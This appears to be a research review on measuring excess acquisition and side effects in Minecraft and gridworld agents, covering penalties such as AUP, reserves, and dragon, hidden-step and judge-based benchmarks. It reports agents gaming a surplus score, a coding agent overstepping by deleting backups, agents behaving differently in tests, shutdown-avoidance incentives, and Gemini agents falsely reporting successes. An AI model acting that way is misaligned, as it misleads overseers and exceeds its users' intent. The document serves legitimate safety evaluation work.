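Here H is the level, a is the amount consumed and Δ is a random whole number from −5 to 3. Without consumption, the level falls by one unit per step on average, so a model that consumes about one unit per step holds it steady. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed. If the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

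Both models mostly kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels to manage, both sometimes drove one of them far too high, often after many steps of sensible behavior. These figures come from one of GPT-4o mini's runs, in which both targets were 100:

| Step | Units consumed for the second level | Distance above its target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 26 | 20 | 284 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
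| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

By step 99, the model was earning 325 points for consumption and losing almost 110,000 for the excess. The reward for consumption is unlikely to fully explain this, because the models also earned it in the single-level test, where they mostly held the level steady.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own earlier answers, which they received in full at every step. The steady increases in this run, usually by five units at a time, fit that explanation. The behavior would still be acquisitive, since the model took far more than its goal required, but shortening the history might be enough to fix it. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the history, which the task doesn't require.

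The models could also gather too little. In a test with a renewable food supply, GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum of 20 and then harvested two, three or four units at a time. Under the test's growth formula, it could have taken five at every step without reducing the stock. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which made the supply grow back more slowly.

These experiments show that a language model can understand a limit, respect it for a while and then go far past it. The paper presents selected failures and no overall rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models that now play Minecraft.

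### Penalties for side effects

Research on side effects had distinguished success from excess several years earlier. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game in which an agent earns points for creating or removing patterns of living cells, which grow and die by fixed rules. Other patterns, coloured green, are worth no points, but they are fragile and often in the agent's way.

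Each test level produces a task score and a separate side-effect score. For the side-effect score, the program runs the level once with the agent and once without it and measures how much the green cells differ between the two runs, so an agent that leaves them alone scores zero.

Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows the results on two versions of the pattern-making task as they increased the penalty.

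| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still surroundings | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Still surroundings | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Still surroundings | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Random growth nearby | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Random growth nearby | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Random growth nearby | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the agent did little damage because it did almost nothing. A score that merged the two columns could have hidden this.

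Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, uses a less direct penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed penalising an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. The researcher supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect to earn from then on if it took action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

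Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward for its main task, R, then becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale is the sum of the values for doing nothing, which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

The vertical bars mean that AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this partly because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In Minecraft, the same feature could discourage hoarding, since a chest full of iron makes many other goals easier. But an iron pickaxe does too, so AUP would penalise the agent for making one even when that was its task. The surplus ratio avoids this problem by subtracting what the goal requires, but someone has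 to list those requirements.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal derived from random exploration. On the pattern-making task with random growth, the AUP agent earned 111 percent of the reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. But on a pattern-removal task, AUP cut side effects by only a quarter, and on a crowded version of the pattern-making task, it also reduced the reward.

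Later work has looked for better ways to apply such penalties. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that can be reused across tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of AUP's values and adjusts λ while the system runs. It provides a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

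### How much reserve is sensible

The surplus ratio depends heavily on the reserve, and a large reserve can be prudent when death or loss is likely. In the Gemini team's playthrough, one death could undo hours of gathering. A researcher who set the reserve at zero would mistake caution for hoarding.

The decision rule that Zhang and colleagues use for tool calls also works for spare items. Let c⁺ be the cost of gathering something that turns out to be unnecessary, and c⁻ the cost of lacking something that turns out to be necessary. Gathering it is worthwhile if the probability of needing it is greater than

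τ = c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

Suppose a spare pickaxe takes 20 seconds to make, and an agent caught without one loses 300 seconds. The agent should carry the spare if the chance of needing it is above 20 / 320, or about 6 percent, even though it will probably never use it. A second spare is less likely to be needed, so the chance of needing it may fall below this threshold.

Researchers need a baseline from skilled players, or from a program that computes how much gathering minimizes expected loss, because they cannot work out these probabilities from the recipes. Human players should have the same instruction, tools and death rule as the agent. They should also have a reason to finish quickly, because many people collect things in Minecraft for fun. The allowance could then be the amount that, say, nine in ten successful players stay below.

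A human baseline can also show that an agent acquires too little. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) compared language models with human experts at running a simulated company's finances. The experts raised $207.1 million, while the models raised $92.4 million. Only 3.4 percent of the experts' actions went to raising funds, so counting attempts to acquire money would have understated their interest in it.

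Computed baselines suit simpler worlds with known rules. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares language-model agents that share an energy supply against a planner acting for the whole group, after checking that sustainable use is possible. Minecraft is too complicated for such an exact calculation, but researchers could simulate a single stage, such as a trip to a cave, with different reserves.

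Even the list of required items can be wrong. In *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), a system chose which tools to acquire for 67 customer-service tasks. In four tasks it missed a tool listed as required, but all four succeeded. In the other 63, it had every listed tool and still failed 22 times. Researchers should therefore check the list against successful runs before using it.

They should also recalculate the result with other reserves. If the reserve in the pickaxe example doubles, agent A's surplus ratio falls from 6 to 3 percent and agent B's from 73 to 65 percent. Agent B still has a much larger surplus, so the exact reserve doesn't affect the comparison. If a modest change in the reserve reversed the order of two agents, the data would not support a ranking.

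### Idle agents

A penalty on items can reward idleness. In SafeLife, agents with a large enough penalty stopped moving entirely. AUP has the same weakness. In the small test worlds that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal usually earned one point and ended the run. Ending the run reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero, so the penalty divided by its scale was 1, and the total reward was 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. With λ above 1, the agent did better by never finishing.

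The simplest reply is to use surplus to describe an agent, not to train it, and to report it alongside the success rate. An agent that stands still then has an empty inventory but a success rate of zero, so readers won't mistake it for a restrained one. Its surplus ratio is also undefined, because it has gathered nothing.

If researchers calculated surplus only over successful runs, an agent that succeeded only in the easiest worlds would have a misleadingly low surplus. They should compare two agents' surplus in worlds where both succeed and report the failures separately.

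Reducing surplus can make agents somewhat less successful. Zhang and colleagues had models review their planned tool calls and remove any that the request did not justify. For moderate and vague requests, this lowered the inflation ratio from 2.28 to 1.68, but it also lowered the share of needed tools that the models called from 94 to 89 percent. When the models justified their calls without removing any, the excess grew slightly.

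### Agents that know the score

An agent that knows how researchers measure surplus can lower its surplus score without gathering less, for example by throwing away extra items just before the final check. Turner and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that the world ends up as it would have without the robot. The surplus ratio prevents this by counting everything the agent gathers instead of what it holds at the end. An agent could still dig up blocks and leave them on the ground, so the game server should record broken blocks too.

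A penalty can also cause unintended damage. In SafeLife, some levels contain yellow patterns that keep growing at random. The simple penalty counted this growth as a change from the starting state, so agents learned to destroy the patterns. On one task, disruption to the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 without a penalty to 0.91 with a small one. Wainwright and Eckersley warn against training agents on the same side-effect measure used to test them.

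Stating the limit in the prompt can change the result without training. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested whether coding agents do more than a harmless request calls for, such as deleting a backup of passwords while tidying a folder. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it did in 17.1 percent of the matched cases when the researchers removed only that statement.

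The prompt "Make one iron pickaxe and gather nothing else" would therefore mostly test whether an agent follows an explicit limit, not how much it gathers when nobody mentions one. Researchers should run the task both with and without the limit. They should also keep the reserve out of the prompt, because an agent may treat an allowance as something to use up. When Zhang and colleagues gave models permission to use more tools than they needed, the number of unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion.

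Capable models may also recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it. Lim and Neo reduce this problem by continuing a real coding session from partway through. A Minecraft test could do the same by loading an ordinary saved game, with a used pickaxe and a half-full chest, and giving the agent one small job. The researcher would then count only the items the agent added.

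## Tests with a fixed end state, hidden requirements or human judges

Researchers can also avoid rewarding collection by using tests that give no credit for items in themselves. A test can have a fixed end state, such as a dead dragon, or leave necessary steps out of the instruction so that the agent has to work out what it needs. People or language models can also judge what the agent did.

### Defeating the Ender Dragon

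Faldor and colleagues gave their four Gemini 4 Argon agents one criterion for success, defeating the Ender Dragon. The agents were free to use any method within the rules of survival mode and to decide how to divide the work. The instructions included no strategy, milestones or reward for items.

The team won in October 2026 after running 2,783 programs and dying 605 times over 27 hours and 14 minutes. Faldor and colleagues divide the route from bare hands to the dragon into thirteen dependent steps. The table lists the main events in their account, which don't match those steps one for one.

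| Event | Time since the first program |
|---|---|
| The team lights a portal to the Nether | 1 h 42 min |
| It has 15 ender pearls in a shared chest | About 5 h 30 min |
| It brings blaze powder back from the Nether | By 10 h 46 min |
| It works out where the stronghold is | 10 h 46 min |
| It activates the End portal with twelve eyes of ender | 13 h 17 min |
| It finds a way to stop the dragon healing | About 21 h |
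| It destroys the last of ten healing crystals | 26 h 35 min |
| The dragon dies | 27 h 14 min |

Each stage depended on earlier ones. To find the stronghold, one player threw two eyes of ender from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 43 metres from the portal room. This saved the team a long search, although a distance score would have rewarded the search.

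### The healing crystals

EviCraft's milestone scale ends with an active End portal. The Gemini team would have reached the maximum score on it with more than half of its run left, and the dragon then killed the players 69 times.

Ten crystals on top of tall obsidian pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. About 21 hours into the run, one player pointed this out and realised that nobody needed a pickaxe to reach them. A player could stack dirt to climb beside a pillar, punch the crystal and dig back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten crystals in the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

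This was the decisive advance, and it required no better equipment. Dirt is one of the easiest items to get, and destroying a crystal adds nothing to an inventory, so the team could have solved its hardest problem without raising its unique-item count.

Items still mattered earlier in the run, but only for what they made possible. The 15 pearls in the chest were close to the number the team needed, since the portal took 12 eyes and the search for the stronghold used two. A sixteenth pearl would not have helped the team kill the dragon unless they lost some of the others.

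The record also contains only weak evidence that the agents could recognise when they were done. They ran 56 more programs during roughly a day of activity after the win, or about two an hour, compared with about 100 an hour before it. The evidence is weak because Faldor and colleagues do not describe what those programs did.

### Limits of a single victory

The playthrough shows that the team could finish the game, but not how reliably. Faldor and colleagues describe only that run, which was the first they tried. A system that wins in one world out of five would sometimes win on its first attempt.

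Besides the Easy setting and Mineflayer's access to hidden information, the team benefited from having four players work together and from how much Gemini 4 Argon knew about Minecraft from its training. But six server restarts interrupted the run, and 22 percent of the programs ended in an error.

A fixed end state also doesn't measure efficiency. The team would have met the same criterion no matter how many times its players died. Faldor and colleagues estimate that the run cost about $520 up to the win, at introductory list prices. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives $810, but that figure also covers the day after the win and a fifth agent that monitored the players.

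The main advantage is that success is hard to fake. The game server recorded the dragon's death, and none of the programs used a server command. The agents' own reports were less reliable. One player's program announced a success that had not happened, and the player retracted the claim two minutes later. Another player burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder and one second later reported coming back with it.

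Tests with a fixed end state can be easier to repeat when they are short. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' *Odyssey*, sets 180 navigation tasks in Minecraft reconstructions of real places. Each task gives the agent a starting point and 2 to 12 destinations to visit in order. Every attempt starts from the same saved version of the map, so researchers can run a task many times and compare agents fairly. However, the tasks give an agent little reason to decide what to gather or make.

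### Steps missing from the instruction

*MineExplorer*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether agents can infer steps missing from their instructions. For example, an agent might need to prepare a suitable tool before mining a certain block. Walking to a visible target does not count as a hidden step.

The benchmark starts from 3,382 of the short tasks in Minecraft Universe. Claude Opus 4.6 removed those that a person who had never played Minecraft could not work out from general knowledge, which left 1,497. The filter allowed mining diamond ore, because people also dig for ore in the real world, but excluded enchanting a sword or building a Nether portal.

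The filter makes it harder for a model to succeed just by remembering recipes. It also removes much of the difficulty of Minecraft's tech tree, so an agent with a high score might still be unable to complete the game.

Language models then combined the remaining tasks into scenes with one to four steps. One model chose the tasks and wrote the instruction, another built the scene, and a third wrote rules for checking each milestone. Two more checked for obscure game mechanics and structural mistakes. Human reviewers accepted 813 of the 1,039 results (78 percent), compared with 44 percent when a single model did all the work.

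Possessions can still count towards a milestone, but only when a step calls for them.

The researchers tested 18 models that play from images of the game. Each attempt lasted up to three minutes of game time. The table shows how often six of them completed the whole task.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
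| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 20.1% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 27.3% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Across all tasks with more than one step, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 23.9 percent of the time.

Some of this fall is simple arithmetic. If an agent completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes k steps with probability

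P = pᵏ

At Claude Opus 4.6's single-step rate of 77.7 percent, this gives 60 percent for two steps and 36 percent for four. The model did much worse. It completed only 57 percent of the individual milestones in two-step tasks, 55 percent in three-step tasks and 53 percent in four-step tasks. Because this rate hardly changed after two steps, most of the decline beyond that point seems to come from having more steps to complete, but the drop between one step and two needs another explanation.

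Hidden requirements may make longer tasks harder, but longer tasks may also involve more walking, and people who reviewed Claude's failures found that navigation was the most common cause. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with every step spelled out. *MineExplorer* includes no such comparison. In one of its examples, the agent has to mine coal and then trade with a villager for a helmet, and the task description already names both steps.

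Running out of time is a less likely explanation. Claude took an average of 107 actions, or about 11 seconds of game time, on the multi-step tasks it completed, so these tasks are very short compared with a playthrough that lasted more than a day. The models tested are also older than Gemini 4 Argon, so the success rates are out of date as a measure of what the best agents can do.

The milestone rules agree reasonably well with human judgement. People rated Claude's performance close to 4 out of 5 on average when the program detected every milestone, and below 3 when it detected none. But Claude Opus 4.6 also filtered the tasks, helped to build the scenes and produced the videos that reviewers watched. This could have favoured it slightly, even though the final scoring used fixed rules.

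### Requests from experienced players

*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from requests that experienced players made to an agent while playing alongside it. These requests often leave out details. In one illustration, a player asks for a pickaxe, and the agent has to remember where the player keeps weapons and ask whether to bring an iron or a diamond one. The agent may ask one such question when it lacks a necessary detail.

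Eight players gave 44 tasks to an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent divided them into 216 smaller tasks and failed 71 of those, or 33 percent. Faulty code caused 24 failures, and problems with items or tools caused 10. Others came from misunderstanding the context (7), phrases such as "the block I'm looking at" (6) and navigation (5).

The rules prohibit commands that create items or teleport the player, and any run that uses one is invalid. They also prohibit searching beyond the part of the map that the server has loaded, which Mohan Doss and colleagues treat as a practical substitute for what the agent can see. However, as in EviCraft's loaded-map condition, the loaded area can include ore behind solid rock. The rules therefore still allow an important shortcut, which is searching for ore that the agent cannot see.

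The checks use changes in the agent's inventory and position, nearby blocks and recent chat, and they return only a pass or a fail. Mohan Doss and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out cost and efficiency, so an agent that gathers far too much can still pass, as it can in *Odyssey*.

Playing with real people also makes the test harder to repeat. After a failure, the player could change the request or guide the agent, and five of the eight players completed a task this way. This resembles how people would use such an agent, but the result depends partly on the player's patience and skill. The study tested only one language model, so it doesn't rank models.

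### People as judges

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) proposed a contest between Minecraft agents on four tasks whose goals are easy to recognise but hard to define in code. An agent would have to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, build a pen for animals in a village, or build a house in the village's style. People who had read the task description would judge the results.

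*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example of how an automatic score can fail. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle forever, collecting items for bonus points, instead of finishing the race.

BASALT gave agents no points for items. In the 2022 contest, agents began the waterfall and building tasks with the main materials, such as a water bucket or fences. The instructions also prohibited harming the village, including by taking animals from existing pens. A program that counted the animals in a new pen would give full credit to an agent that stole them from villagers, but a judge watching the video could mark it down.

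Agents also had to decide when to stop in each task. In 2022, an agent ended an attempt by pressing the Escape key, which also took the picture of the waterfall. One of the best agents in the 2021 contest had learned to stay near its waterfall and end the attempt instead of wandering off. Shah and colleagues describe this as a major difference between success and failure on that task. To keep the agent from stopping too early, its designers let it end an attempt only when its confidence passed a threshold.

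### Scoring by comparison

BASALT's judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill converted these choices into a score for each agent. The organisers then adjusted the scores on each task:

z = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is an agent's rating, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of all ratings on that task. Dividing by at least 1 keeps tiny differences from becoming large when all agents perform alike. Each year's final ranking used the adjusted scores from all four tasks.

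In 2021, the top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Shah and colleagues think another round of judging could have changed their order, although all three were well ahead of the fourth team, at 0.05. The scores also depend on which agents take part, so scores from different years are not comparable.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the 2022 contest, including those of two human experts and an agent that acted at random.

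| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, in second place | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Basic imitation agent | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

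The 65 judges provided 3,049 usable comparisons, after the organisers discarded 417 poor answers. Between 28 and 44 percent were draws, depending on the task. A draw takes as much effort to collect as any other answer but is less useful for ranking the agents.

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) put the total work for *BEDD* at 273 hours, or a little over five minutes per comparison. They published the judgements and videos so that later researchers could compare a new agent with 17 earlier players without starting again, though new comparisons still need human judges.

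The judges also answered more specific questions, which gave details that a pass-or-fail result would not. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. In the cave task, it could reach places likely to have caves but had trouble finding one, which suggests that its weakness was recognising caves.

Answers to these extra questions need careful interpretation, because an agent can leave a village undamaged by achieving nothing there, as with SafeLife's idle agents. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on almost everything except avoiding harm.

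Milani and colleagues also used two simple counts to monitor progress: movement key presses for distance and right mouse clicks for blocks placed. Human players took around 180 clicks to build a house. The researchers warn against training agents to raise these counts, because an agent could easily do so without building a house.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge many more attempts than people can, at much lower cost. In *MineAnyBuild*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 as a judge for part of a set of about 4,000 spatial-planning tasks. Around half the tasks are questions about images, such as whether two shapes made of blocks are the same shape seen from different angles. In others, a model has to design a building or a piece of furniture.

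For the design tasks, the model writes a grid that specifies the type of block in each position, and a program places the blocks. The model gathers nothing, so the test measures design without acquisition. GPT-4.1 scores several aspects of each design, and Wei and colleagues combine these scores into a mark out of 10. Plans that will not run get zero.

GPT-4o had the best overall score among 13 models, with 41.02 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with 40.70 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 40.54. The published figures show that the overall score gives equal weight to five parts:

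| Part | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing from a general instruction | 3.27 | 3.48 | 3.53 |
| Following exact positions | 4.75 | 5.07 | 4.80 |
| Recognising rotated shapes | 2.44 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| Creativity | 2.73 | 3.10 | 2.73 |
| Common sense about space | 7.32 | 6.94 | 7.52 |

GPT-4o leads because of the rotated-shape questions, of which it answered 24.4 percent correctly. Those questions have either four options or two, so random guessing would average at least 25 percent. Without them, GPT-4o would fall behind the other two models. The ranking of these three models, all from 2025 or earlier, therefore means very little.

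A low creativity score can also reflect a badly formatted grid instead of a dull idea. Some smaller models scored below 1 mainly because their plans would not run. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to set standards for creativity and get judges to agree on them.

Smyth and Suglia had their version of Voyager try to build five structures, ten times each. The table compares GPT-4o's verdicts with the researchers' own checks.

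| Structure | Successes according to GPT-4o | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wall | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Staircase | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Nether portal | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Pyramid | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Both mistakes involved the pyramid, where half of the reported successes were false. A judge that makes only two errors in fifty can therefore still be unreliable on one kind of task. The agent actually succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts on flat ground and 6 of 25 in ordinary terrain.

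Smyth and Suglia changed the curriculum's goal from discovering diverse things to building as many diverse things as possible. This moved the reward away from possessions, but a count of different structures still has no natural stopping point. They also prompted the agent to carry at least 16 blocks of dirt before building anything, in case it needs them as scaffolding. Anyone measuring surplus would have to treat that dirt as a sensible reserve.

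People do not always agree with each other either. In *PlaySuite* (2026), six people rated progress in 60 videos of other games on a five-level scale. Their agreement was 0.62 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two people's ratings were within one level of each other 93 percent of the time. Ratings from the model Qwen3.5-9B were within one level of a person's 90 percent of the time, compared with only 77 percent for Gemma-4-31B, so the choice of judge can change the results.

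Some building tasks don't need a judge. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) offers 723 expert-written construction instructions whose results a program can check. A program is better for checking a wall of a given size, since it can count the blocks. A judge is worth the extra cost and error when the instruction asks for something like a beautiful waterfall, which no one has managed to define as a list of blocks.

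### Comparing the tests

| | Fixed end state | Hidden requirements | Human or model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | Clear, such as the dragon's death | Clear, once the agent completes the last step | Clear when the agent must end the attempt, otherwise up to the researcher |
| Cost | High for the dragon, low for short routes | Low per attempt, but people must check the tasks first | High with people, lower with a model |
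| Repeatability | Good from a saved world, unknown for the dragon | Good with fixed scenes, poor with live players | Moderate, since close rankings can change |
| Resistance to gaming | High if the game records the result | Fairly high if the rules match the task | Depends on what the judge can see and recognise |

An agent could pass any of these tests while gathering far more than it needed. Human judges are the most likely to notice this, because they watch the whole attempt and can answer several questions about it. BASALT's judges compared agents on harm and on how human they seemed. Researchers could also ask them which agent gathered more than the task required, and compare their answers with a count from the game server.
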